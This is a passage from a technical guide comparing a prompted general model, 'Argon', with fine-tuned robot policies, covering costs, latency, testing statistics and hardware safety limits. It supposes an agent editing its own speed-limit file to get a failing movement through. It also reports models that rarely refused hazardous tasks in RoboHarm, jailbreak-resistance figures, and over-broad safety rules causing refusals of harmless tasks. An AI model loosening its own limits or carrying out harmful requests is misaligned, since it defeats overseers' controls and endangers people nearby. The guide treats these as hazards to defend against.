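The number of demonstrations needed depends on the task. The first Gemini Robotics VLA, from 2025, learned some short tasks from as few as 100. For long, delicate tasks, such as folding an origami fox, Google used between 2,000 and 5,000 per task. If each took two minutes, 2,000 would take about 67 hours of steering the robot.

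### How fast each one reacts

A VLA usually outputs a short sequence of motor commands, called an action chunk. The robot carries out part of the chunk while the network computes the next one from a newer image.

The first Gemini Robotics VLA needed about 250 milliseconds to turn a picture into a chunk of commands, and the robot received 50 commands per second. Each chunk therefore had to contain at least 13 commands to keep the arm moving until the next chunk arrived. Longer chunks make the movement smoother, but the arm spends more time acting on an old picture.

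Argon makes 2 to 20 calls over a whole task. It can use a new image to change its plan only once per call, or roughly every seven seconds at its launch speed.

On a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm per second, a part travels 2.5 cm in 250 milliseconds and 70 cm in seven seconds. A VLA can follow the part by correcting its aim several times a second. With Argon, the developer would need either other software that predicts where the part will be or a program that tracks it without calling the model.

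The same difference matters when the robot touches something. A bulb that starts to tilt in its socket can jam within a fraction of a second, long before Argon's next turn. Rao's `move_until_contact` solves part of the problem because the harness stops the arm without waiting for Argon, but someone has to write a rule like this in advance for every kind of contact.

### The two approaches compared

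The table uses published numbers where they exist, along with the cost and timing estimates for the 12-call mug and napkin example.

| | Prompting Argon | Fine-tuning a VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None, or a few examples in the prompt | Fewer than 200 examples for On-Device 2 on a new two-armed robot; thousands for some long tasks |
| Setup work | Calibrated camera, control server and about a dozen commands | Steering equipment, recording, training and testing; a few hours of adaptation for On-Device 2 |
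| Reaction to a new picture | About every 7 seconds | About 4 times a second for the 2025 VLA |
| Dexterity | Limited by the commands; no published success rate on a real arm | 32% to 92% for Gemini Robotics 2 with five-fingered hands |
| New task | Often a change to the prompt | Sometimes only a new instruction, otherwise more examples |
| New robot | New calibration, joint geometry and settings | More examples, or none if the VLA already knows the robot |
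| Running cost | $0.41 per attempt, or $0.89 with the assumed reasoning tokens | Computer and electricity for a local model; no public price for Google's VLAs |
| Network | Needed for every call | Not needed for On-Device 2 |
| Inspection | Readable commands and a short stated reason | Streams of joint positions from a network that nobody can easily read |

A robot with a trained policy may still need a network connection. The 2025 VLA ran mostly in Google's data centres, with a smaller part on the robot's own computer. A developer whose robot must keep working when the connection drops needs a model that runs locally.

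Using a new robot is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. Gemini Robotics 1.5 could control a two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and an Apollo humanoid without further training for each one, and could transfer some skills between them. Parada says On-Device 2 uses the same technique. In Google's examples, it runs on Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots, which differ widely in shape and sensors.

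Argon is easier to inspect than a vision-language-action model (VLA) because a bad command such as `grasp(x=0.53)` is visible in the log, and the developer can compare it with the image. The one-sentence reason beside the command is less reliable, since a model can give a sensible explanation that doesn't match how it made the choice. With a VLA, the developer has to work backwards from recordings, perhaps by moving a lamp or changing the tablecloth to find out what causes the failures, and the fix is usually more training data.

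To compare the costs, divide the extra cost of setting up the trained policy by the amount it saves on each attempt:

`attempts to break even = extra setup cost ÷ saving per attempt`

If the demonstrations, training and graphics card cost $3,000 more than setting up Argon's harness, fine-tuning breaks even after about 7,300 attempts at $0.41 each, or 3,400 at $0.89. At 200 attempts a day, that takes 37 or 17 days. The $3,000 is an assumption, and the calculation treats both methods as equally reliable and leaves out electricity and the value of time. Twelve calls to Argon add about 84 seconds of waiting to each attempt, which could cost more than the tokens on a busy production line.

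### What trained policies can do

Google DeepMind published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 on 11 kinds of task. The same trained network performed all the tasks, with three combinations of robot and hand.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting various tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |
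| Apollo 2, using its whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |

With the same robot and hands, the model's success rate is 56 percentage points higher for unscrewing a bulb than for screwing one in. Unscrewing only requires the hand to grip and turn the bulb, while screwing one in also requires it to line up the threads and keep the bulb straight, so a small error at the start can ruin the attempt. Google DeepMind lists screwing in a bulb among the delicate actions the model can complete, but the model succeeds about one time in three.

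Simple grippers did better on average than five-fingered hands, at 81% against 49%. The two groups had no task in common, so a gripper wouldn't necessarily seal the bag more reliably. But a developer who can choose the hardware should still try a gripper first if the task allows it.

These results are for a general model, and further training on a single task might raise them considerably. On-Device 2 is harder to judge because all 11 success rates are for the larger model. Adapting On-Device 2 usually takes fewer than 200 examples, but that figure doesn't show how well the adapted model performs. It therefore makes sense for developers to plan for a second round of demonstrations after the first tests.

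Google's newer VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, improved on many of the delicate tasks. 智东西 reports these results from Google's tests:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take a mug off a hook and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
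| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Success rates rose by 30% to 100% across more than 200 tasks, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a 30% increase would raise a success rate of 50% to 65%. The robots also worked 20% to 30% faster, so a 35-second task would take 27 to 29 seconds.

The individual results are harder to interpret. A rise from 0% to 93% may come from a better network, new demonstrations of toolboxes, or both. New demonstrations would be the more encouraging explanation for developers, since anyone who can fine-tune the model can collect them.

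Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" for Gemini Robotics 2.5 on its product page. That may be fair for the tongs task, but not for folding trousers, which most people can do nearly every time.

The strongest factory result is the 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz trial. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the trial took place on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It used loose metal brackets, which the line needed in a set order.

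According to 智东西, Apptronik's Jeff Cardenas says the model improved markedly after only a few weeks of further training and lost little performance when the robot moved to the real line. That is much longer than the few hours Parada gives for adapting On-Device 2. The two figures are consistent if a few hours are enough to get a new robot moving and the weeks are spent making one task reliable.

The 96% is the combined result of the planner and the VLA. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google has not disclosed the time per task or the pace of the line. Without the pace, a manufacturer can't tell whether the robot could replace an existing work station.

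### Learning from practice with RECAP

A policy that only copies demonstrations will struggle to become better than the person who recorded them, and it often moves more slowly. Physical Intelligence addressed this in 2025 with RECAP, a method for improving a VLA through its own attempts. It builds on a value function like the ones used for scoring recordings:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy. A person watches and takes over when it makes a mistake.
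2. The value function scores each moment of the attempt.
3. Software marks each movement as better or worse than the value function expected.
4. The policy trains on everything, including the failures, with these marks as part of its input.
5. On the next attempts, the developer sets the input to "better", and the policy produces the kind of movement that earned that mark.

RECAP trains on bad movements with full influence but labels them "worse", so the network learns what distinguishes them from good ones. In the weighting method from the napkin example, a slip has little influence on training.

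On some of its hardest tasks, Physical Intelligence more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Robots running the resulting policy made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

The method requires a policy that already succeeds some of the time, a robot that can practise for long periods, and someone to step in. That is far too much work for a task the robot will do a hundred times in total, but if the robot will do the task every day, halving the failures could be worth more than any change to a prompt.

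### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has published a trial of Argon and a fine-tuned policy on the same tasks with the same real robot. RoboColiseum's comparison with specialised policies comes closest, but it was in simulation and had no overall winner.

Comparing numbers from separate tests would be misleading. The 96% at Mercedes-Benz comes from a policy trained for weeks on one kind of task, and Rao's video of the mug and napkin gives no success rate. Even "pick" can mean taking a foam block off an empty table or pulling one bracket out of a tangled pile.

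A fair trial would give both methods the same robot, objects and starting positions, and count the hours spent on each. If the developer spends two weeks on demonstrations and one afternoon on Argon's harness, the result partly reflects the difference in effort. The trial can also favor Argon unfairly, because a `grasp` command in its harness may have already taken an engineer months to build.

### Using Argon and a trained policy together

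A developer can give Argon a VLA as a tool, much as Hansen and Xu do with ER 2. Argon then plans and checks the steps while the VLA handles physical contact.

Argon and a fine-tuned policy can also share a single movement. To hang a mug on a hook, Argon could use `goto` to bring the mug near the hook and let the policy do the last 5 cm. The policy needs demonstrations of only that last part. The demonstrations should start from a range of positions, because Argon may leave the mug a centimetre or two from where a person would have put it. If every demonstration starts in the same place, the policy may fail as soon as it takes over.

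**Making training data.** Argon can produce simulated episodes, as in Google's test with 77 table tasks, or control a real arm while the harness records. If half its attempts succeed, 200 good recordings require 400 attempts. Each attempt takes 84 seconds of waiting and 40 seconds of movement, so the full set takes nearly 14 hours and costs between $164 and $356 in tokens. A person could steer the arm through 200 examples in about two hours, plus resets, so recording Argon on a real arm makes sense mainly where the arm can reset the scene itself and run overnight.

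The developer should cut the waiting out of these recordings, or the policy will learn to stand still for seven seconds before every movement. The policy will also copy the way Argon moves the robot, including unnecessary detours, so practice with a method like RECAP would be a sensible next step. Before starting, the developer should check Google's terms on using Argon's output to train other models.

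Argon can serve as a stopgap while the developer collects demonstrations. Its failures show which part of the task needs demonstrations. If the arm finds the mug every time but keeps dropping it at the hook, the developer can record 100 examples of hanging a mug and leave the rest to Argon. Trying Argon first also takes little effort and can show that a task needs no training at all.

### Will general models take over robot control?

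The main argument for general models is how fast they are improving. In XDOF's tests on real two-armed robots, the average success rate of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in two months. Developers get such an improvement by changing a model name, whereas a fine-tuned policy stays the same until someone retrains it.

General models also start with knowledge that would take many demonstrations to teach. They can read a label, look up a recycling rule or work out that a mug must be upright before anything goes inside. A slow model can also write a program that reacts quickly, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in simulation to fit a part onto a moving cart.

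People who expect trained policies to remain necessary can point to touch and speed. A picture doesn't show how hard a finger is pressing on a ziplock seal, and text from the internet describes such forces only vaguely. Robot recordings capture the movements that worked, and some also include force. A person could hardly write down how much to squeeze a pair of tongs for each kind of pastry, but Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded every time in Google's test with tongs.

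However, trained policies learn inefficiently. Rao told reporters that true dexterity is still a distant goal and that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A home robot will never have enough demonstrations if each new garment takes another hundred.

Much of the disagreement is about delay. To match the 2025 VLA's speed, Argon would have to reply about 28 times as fast. Small general models can already answer in around 0.3 seconds, but they make more mistakes. If a future model combines that speed with Argon's judgement, and its makers also train it on robot data, the distinction between general models and trained policies will largely disappear. Google already developed its VLAs from Gemini, so the predictions that general models will take over and that trained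 policies will stay necessary could both be true of the same network.

Developers still have good reason to train a policy when a task depends on touch or speed. A general model can plan, recognise objects and deal with unusual requests without any demonstrations, so needing those abilities is not a good reason to train one.

### Which to choose

| Situation | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will do the task a few dozen times | Argon | Recording demonstrations would take longer than the task |
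| The robot will repeat one task thousands of times | Fine-tuned policy | Waiting and token costs add up |
| Objects are always in the same place | Ordinary fixed program | Neither kind of model is necessary |
| Success depends on constant small corrections | Fine-tuned policy | Argon sees the result too late |
| The movements stay the same but the goals change | Argon or ER 2, directing a policy | The planner handles new goals without new demonstrations |
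| The network is unreliable | Local policy, or a program that Argon wrote in advance | The robot can keep working offline |
| Someone has to approve the movements first | Program written by Argon | A person can read and test it before it runs |
| Nobody knows yet how hard the task is | Argon, with every attempt recorded | The failures show where training would help |

For a one-off laboratory task, a researcher wants an arm to sort 24 sealed plastic vials into two trays by cap colour. The arm and its harness already work, and each vial has plenty of room around it.

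Argon is the obvious choice for sorting these 24 vials. Collecting even 200 demonstrations for fine-tuning would mean sorting the whole set more than eight times first. At three calls per vial, Argon needs 72 calls, which cost about $2.50 and add about eight minutes of waiting. With 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, the cost rises to about $5.30 and the wait to about half an hour.

The researcher could save most of that time by having Argon write one program that finds each vial, checks the colour and moves it. If the vials were thin glass and had to go into tight holes, a person should probably move them, because the task is too short to justify training a policy and a mistake could destroy a sample.

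A manufacturer needs a robot to take a metal bracket from a bin every 30 seconds, or 960 times in an eight-hour shift. The brackets lie in a loose pile, so the robot can't rely on a fixed program that returns to the same spot each time.

Argon's hover pattern takes 4 to 7 calls, which adds 28 to 49 seconds of waiting to the time spent moving. That would be too slow for the line and would cost $134 to $230 per shift. A fine-tuned VLA is the better fit, but the manufacturer should first get a quote for a conventional bin-picking system, which uses a 3D camera and software made for this job.

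At a success rate of 96% per bracket, the VLA would still fail about 38 times per shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each failure. Leaving a bracket in the bin delays the work by a few seconds, but putting the wrong one in the tray may stop the line. A scale or camera under the tray could catch many of these errors without another model.

Away from the line, Argon could still build simulated bins for training and review the day's failures overnight at the batch price. The factory's production software can supply the order of the parts directly, so no language model has to work it out.

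A laundry wants two robot arms to fold towels, shirts and trousers. Cloth changes shape with every grasp and its corners are often hidden, so a position that was correct in the last picture may now be wrong.

Towel folding is worth trying with Argon for an afternoon, because the task can be done slowly. But in earlier tests with a towel and a dress, the models mostly failed without examples.

To fold a mixture of clothes, the laundry will need a trained policy and demonstrations of each type of garment, including crumpled ones and folds that went wrong halfway. Even Gemini Robotics 2.5 folded trousers only 40% of the time in Google's tests. A failed fold does no harm, so the robot can shake out the trousers and start again. If the attempts were independent, it would need an average of 2.5 attempts.

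Because the robot would fold shirts all day, practice with RECAP is likely to be worth the effort. Argon could judge from a picture whether each fold is good enough and label the recordings for the next round of training. A person would still have to collect the first demonstrations and untangle any shirts the robot knots.

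## Testing a robot setup and limiting the harm it can do

Whichever approach a developer chooses, the robot will eventually do something unexpected. Developers can run tests to estimate how often this happens and build limits into the robot to keep the damage small.

Testing a robot program takes more work than testing ordinary software, where a developer can rerun a set of tests after every edit with almost no effort. A robot program has to run on a robot or in a simulator, and then someone has to decide whether it worked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for the physical world, argues that these programs are becoming easy to write but that trustworthy evidence about what they do is still hard to get.

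### A test procedure

1. Write down what counts as success and how many trials there will be.
2. Run the task in simulation.
3. Run it on the robot at low speed.
4. Vary the objects, their positions and the lighting.
5. Count every attempt.
6. Log every time a person steps in.
7. Repeat the test after any model update, and after changes to the prompt or camera.

The success rule from the section on labelling is a good start for the mug and napkin. The developer should add a time limit, and a rule about damage so that testers know how to score an attempt in which the napkin goes in but a glass falls off the table.

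The instruction also has to match the rule for judging success, or an agent can do exactly what it was told and still fail. Li and colleagues note that, in an analysis of failed attempts by the OpenRUA coding agent, about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted.

A person is the best judge for the first tests. On FailBench, which tests how well vision-language models judge robot attempts, the best of 13 judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly. If a judge were right 77% of the time on both, a robot that succeeds in 90% of trials would appear to succeed in 72%, and one that succeeds in 60% would appear to succeed in 55%. The 30-point gap between the robots would shrink to about 16 points.

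The developer can also use the simulator to test safely how the harness handles faults. They can send the mug's position in centimetres instead of metres, send the same command twice or cut the connection mid-movement, and see whether the simulated arm refuses or stops. But simulated successes should not be included in the final count. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, an online essay, argues that sandboxes, dry runs and rollbacks give only estimates once a model has a body. Rolling back the software also doesn't undo physical damage, such as a broken glass.

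The first run on the real arm should have no objects on the table and someone's hand on the emergency stop. Later runs should use soft objects, then the real ones. Some problems appear only at higher speeds. A napkin that stays in the gripper at 3 cm per second may swing loose at 10, so the developer should raise the speed in stages and count only trials at working speed towards the result. A throw can't be tested slowly, so keeping people out of the way is even more important.

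Three mugs, five positions and two kinds of lighting make 30 combinations. The developer should run them in random order, because if all the dim trials come last, a drop in success could be due to the light or to a camera that slipped during the afternoon. Variation matters for trained policies too. The model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 lists a limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in training as a known weakness (Google DeepMind, 2026).

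Every planned trial counts toward the success rate, including those that never finish. Suppose the arm succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, fails in three and doesn't finish the other three because the API doesn't reply. The success rate is 70%. Leaving out the three connection failures would raise it to 82%, even though the robot didn't complete the user's task in those trials either.

A trial in which somebody nudges the mug back into reach should be recorded separately, not counted as a success. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends that tests of robot agents account for human interventions and separate failures of perception from failures of planning. This requires a log of every picture, measurement and command, along with the exact model name and prompt. If Argon misread the napkin's position, the recorded position won't match the picture. If the position is right but Argon tried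 to put the napkin into a mug that was still lying down, the plan was at fault.

A model can change while its name stays the same, as Google warns for its preview models. The most informative way to test an update is to run both versions on the same arrangements and compare the cases where their outcomes differ. For example, the new version might fail in six arrangements that the old one handled and do better in none. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, and all six would favour the same version only about 3% of the time. To make this comparison, the developer needs either the old version's saved results or continued access to the old model.

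### What a small number of trials can prove

Suppose a developer plans seven trials and all seven succeed. The true success rate could still be well below 100%. The usual lower bound is the rate at which seven successes in a row would happen just 5% of the time:

`0.05^(1/7) ≈ 65%`

So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is above about 65%. More trials without a failure raise the bound, but slowly:

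| Trials, all successful | The success rate is above |
|---|---|
| 7 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure lowers the bound noticeably. With 19 successes in 20 trials, it is about 78%.

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the number of trials in advance. It doesn't apply to a streak picked from a longer series, as Apollo's seven cornhole throws in a row may have been. A robot that succeeds in 60% of its throws has about a 3% chance of making seven out of seven. But if it throws 40 times, it has about a 35% chance of making at least seven in a row.

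Comparisons need even more trials, because chance affects both results. Take the rise from 56% to 75% that Google reported after training on simulated table tasks. With `n` trials before and `n` after, an approximate 95% interval for the improvement is:

`0.75 − 0.56 ± 1.96 × √((0.56 × 0.44 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ n)`

| Trials before and after | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20 each | −10 to 48 |
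| 50 each | 1 to 37 |
| 100 each | 6 to 32 |
| 400 each | 13 to 25 |

With 20 trials each, the robot might have become worse. With 100 each, it almost certainly improved, but the gain could be anywhere from modest to very large. Google hasn't published its number of trials, so outsiders can't tell which row applies.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean safety record can prove. If nothing harmful happens in `n` trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about `3 ÷ n`. After 100 trials without an accident, the rate could still be about 3%, which would mean six accidents a day for an arm that makes 200 attempts daily. Ruling out rare accidents by testing alone would take thousands of trials, so the developer needs other protections.

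For most tasks, 100 trials are affordable. In the 12-call example, they cost $41 at December prices, or $89 if the assumed reasoning tokens are included. Each trial takes 84 seconds of waiting and 40 seconds of movement, so 100 trials take about three and a half hours, plus the time to reset the table.

### Limits that belong outside the model

The table lists protections that work whatever the model does. The settings are examples for the mug arm, and another robot may need quite different ones.

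| Protection | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace limit | Refuses movements that take any part of the arm outside a set area | A box above the table, ending 10 cm from the edge |
| Speed limit | Caps the speed of the gripper and every joint | 10 cm per second at the gripper |
| Force threshold | Stops the arm when it pushes or pulls too hard | 10 newtons |
| Command checking | Rejects unknown, badly formed or outdated commands | Only the dozen commands in Rao's prompt |
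| Connection timeout | Puts the robot into a safe state when messages stop | Half a second without a signal from the control program |
| Emergency stop | Cuts power to the motors | A wired button within reach |

**Workspace.** The software has to check the whole arm along its whole path, not just where the gripper will end up. The elbow can swing outside the allowed workspace while the gripper stays inside, and a straight path between two permitted points can pass through the camera stand.

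**Speed.** After something triggers a stop, the arm keeps moving for a distance of:

`speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)`

With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², an arm needs a little over 1 cm to stop from 10 cm per second, and 35 cm to stop from 1 m per second. A force threshold therefore protects much less at high speed, because the arm travels farther after it detects contact.

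**Force.** The drawer in the simulation example needed at most 3.7 newtons to open, so a limit of 10 newtons allows normal pulls and stops the arm if the drawer jams. A limit just above 3.7 would cause false alarms whenever the drawer sticks a little. Rao's `move_until_contact` uses contact to find a surface, whereas this limit has to work during every command, including those in which nobody expects contact.

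In its Spot project, Boston Dynamics limited the commands the planner could give by restricting it to a fixed set of tools. Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 developer guide* puts a layer of ordinary software between the model and the robot to check permissions, limit how often commands arrive and log every command.

Rejecting a bad command is safer than correcting it. If Argon sends `x=35` instead of `x=0.35`, a server that trims the number to the nearest permitted value will send the arm to the far edge of the table. If the server instead rejects the command with an error such as "x must be between 0.15 and 0.60 metres", Argon can fix the mistake on the next turn.

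**Timeouts.** If Argon doesn't reply, the arm can wait where it is, and the program can end the run after a minute. The control program can also crash, so it should send the robot a regular signal, and the robot should enter a safe state if the signal stops. The safe state depends on the robot and the task. An arm on a table can stop and hold still, but Spot should lower any raised foot first, and a gripper holding a full cup should stay closed.

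The emergency stop button should cut motor power without going through the developer's computer, so that it works even when the software has frozen. Some small arms have no brakes and drop when they lose power, so the developer should check for this before putting anything fragile under the gripper. The developer should also test the button at the start of every session.

The limits also have to be kept where Argon can't change them. An agent that can run commands on the developer's computer may be able to edit the file that stores the speed limit, and it might do so if a movement keeps failing and a higher limit would fix it. It is better to keep the limits in the robot's own controller or on a second computer that the agent can't access.

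### Why a prompt cannot replace them

An instruction such as "Never leave the workspace" affects which commands Argon is likely to send, but not how the arm responds to a bad one. Argon may also cause harm while trying to follow the rule if it misreads the grid or doesn't see a hand reaching in from the side.

Argon's slow replies are another reason. A force threshold in the controller reacts within a fraction of a second, while Argon may need seven.

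Tests on real robots suggest that models don't reliably refuse dangerous work either. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 controlled two-armed robots and were repeatedly asked to do five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials. Twenty of them came from one model refusing one task, and the other 280 trials produced two. A trial without a refusal didn't necessarily end in harm, since the robot may have failed at the task. RoboHarm didn't include Argon.

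Physical limits also don't prevent every harm. An arm can stay within its speed, force and workspace limits while pouring bleach into the wrong bottle, and a force sensor can't tell bleach from water. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that robot safety work has concentrated on stopping robots from bumping into people and leaves the model's decisions unguarded. That seems too strong for the whole field, since several groups now test those decisions. For hazards like the bleach, the developer has to keep the dangerous item out of the robot's reach, have a person approve the step or rely on the model's judgement.

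### Google's tests of a model's judgement

Google has tested that judgement with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The first, released in March 2025, is a dataset for checking whether models understand the consequences of robot actions. According to Pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, Google also kept collision avoidance and force limits.

*ASIMOV Benchmark v2* describes the second version, which uses realistic images and videos of situations going from safe to unsafe. These are based on written accounts of injuries and on safety constraints for robots. The model has to recognise the risk, reason about it and decide when to intervene. Other questions test whether it stays within the limits of a particular robot.

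Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* includes a video question in which a child is near an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds into the video as the last possible moment to intervene. A monitor that took seven seconds to reply could give the right answer too late to prevent the shock.

A model can also answer a question about a video well and still produce an unsafe plan. AgentSafe, a simulated test from another group, contains 1,350 hazardous tasks and scores perception, planning and execution separately. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that many agents noticed the hazard but didn't plan and act safely.

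ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada announced in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, comes closer to this problem. It tests a planner that directs a VLA, and covers three abilities:

- **Refusing unsafe tool calls.** The planner should stop a call that would break a safety rule, such as having the VLA lift a pan of hot oil over someone's hand.
- **Judging feasibility.** It should predict whether the robot can do the task at all. An arm that can carry 1 kg shouldn't try to lift a 3 kg pot.
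- **Asking for help.** When it isn't sure, for example which of two unlabelled bottles holds water, it should ask a person before the robot moves.

The pan, pot and bottles are invented examples. The three abilities can conflict, because a planner that refuses everything avoids all unsafe calls but finishes no tasks. So a useful score must include safe, feasible tasks that the planner should accept.

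Parada gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refers readers to a separate safety report. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 and other leading models on two other tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting people nearby. ER 2 also stopped a humanoid when a person came close and let it resume once the area was clear. Google DeepMind warns that an earlier version of this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Safety-rated systems, such as the light curtains that stop factory machines, have had their failure rates assessed against a standard. A planner that watches for people is a sensible addition to such a system but can't replace it.

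Google doesn't seem to have published a score for Argon on any of these tests. The original ASIMOV-Agentic comparison couldn't have included Argon, which came out two months later. The only robot-safety figure for Argon came on 10 November, when Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of whether robot systems resist unsafe requests disguised as routine work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Argon and 82% for ER 2, but adds that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark.

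If both figures are shares of attacks resisted, five of every 1,000 attacks would succeed against Argon and about 180 against ER 2. That is a reason to prefer Argon where strangers can talk to the robot. But most accidents on a developer's desk won't involve an attack, and resisting attacks is weak evidence that a model will notice a hand under the gripper.

Developers can fill part of the gap with their own tests. The ASIMOV-Agentic dataset is public on Hugging Face under a licence that permits reuse with credit, according to gmagazine. Developers could usefully add twenty questions written for their own robot, half about tasks it should refuse and half about similar tasks it should accept.

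### What Google's rules allow

In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind tells users "to not use the Robotics Models for safety-critical applications or work". This covers healthcare, transportation and any other area where a failure could foreseeably kill or injure someone or damage property, so it rules out a robot that hands out medicine. Users must also exercise discretion before putting these models into production, commercial or public settings, which still leaves room for a factory trial.

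This ban doesn't appear to cover Argon, because the card never mentions Argon and "the Robotics Models" most naturally means the Gemini Robotics family. The ban would still apply to a setup in which Argon plans and ER 2 checks the result, because that setup uses ER 2. The card also refers users to the general terms of the Gemini API and Google Cloud, which presumably apply to Argon too. A company should read those terms before it puts a robot near the public.

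Google rules out safety-critical use of ER 2, even though it trained and tested that model for work with robots. The cautious choice is to follow the same rule with Argon until Google publishes more, because the lack of a ban for Argon is not permission. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines misuse of Argon for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, but its misuse chapters have no section on robots.

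Google DeepMind says it hasn't tested its robot models on every make of robot, and that users are responsible for operating the models and equipment safely.

### Troubleshooting

The earlier table of grasping failures covers an arm that closes its gripper without picking anything up. The table below covers problems in the rest of the setup. For most of them, reading the log is a faster way to find the cause than changing the prompt.

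| Symptom | Likely causes | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Argon replies, but the robot doesn't move | No program runs the commands, or a cloud agent is calling its own 127.0.0.1 | Whether the request appears in the server's log |
| The server rejects every movement | Centimetres instead of metres, or a workspace box in the wrong place | The numbers in the last rejected command |
| The arm stops in open space | Force threshold too low, or a cable pulling on the arm | The force reading at the moment it stopped |
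| The robot pauses at irregular intervals | Slow replies, rate limits or a weak network | Error codes and reply times from the API |
| The robot does the same movement twice | The program sent a command again after losing the reply | Whether both commands have the same number |
| The task works in simulation but not on the robot | Wrong friction, mass or motor delay | A real attempt, replayed in the simulator |
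| Success depends on the time of day | Glare, shadows or a change in camera exposure | Pictures from a good and a bad trial, side by side |
| Success falls although nobody changed anything | A model update or a camera that has moved | The model name in the log, then the calibration |
| Reported success is high, but the table is a mess | A loose success rule or a poor judge | Twenty recordings, scored by a person |
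| The robot refuses harmless tasks | A safety instruction that is too broad | The same task with that instruction removed, in simulation |
| Each attempt becomes slower and more expensive | Old pictures in the conversation, or more reasoning | Input and reasoning tokens for each call |
| The emergency stop works, but the arm drops | No brakes on the joints | The maker's manual, before the next trial |
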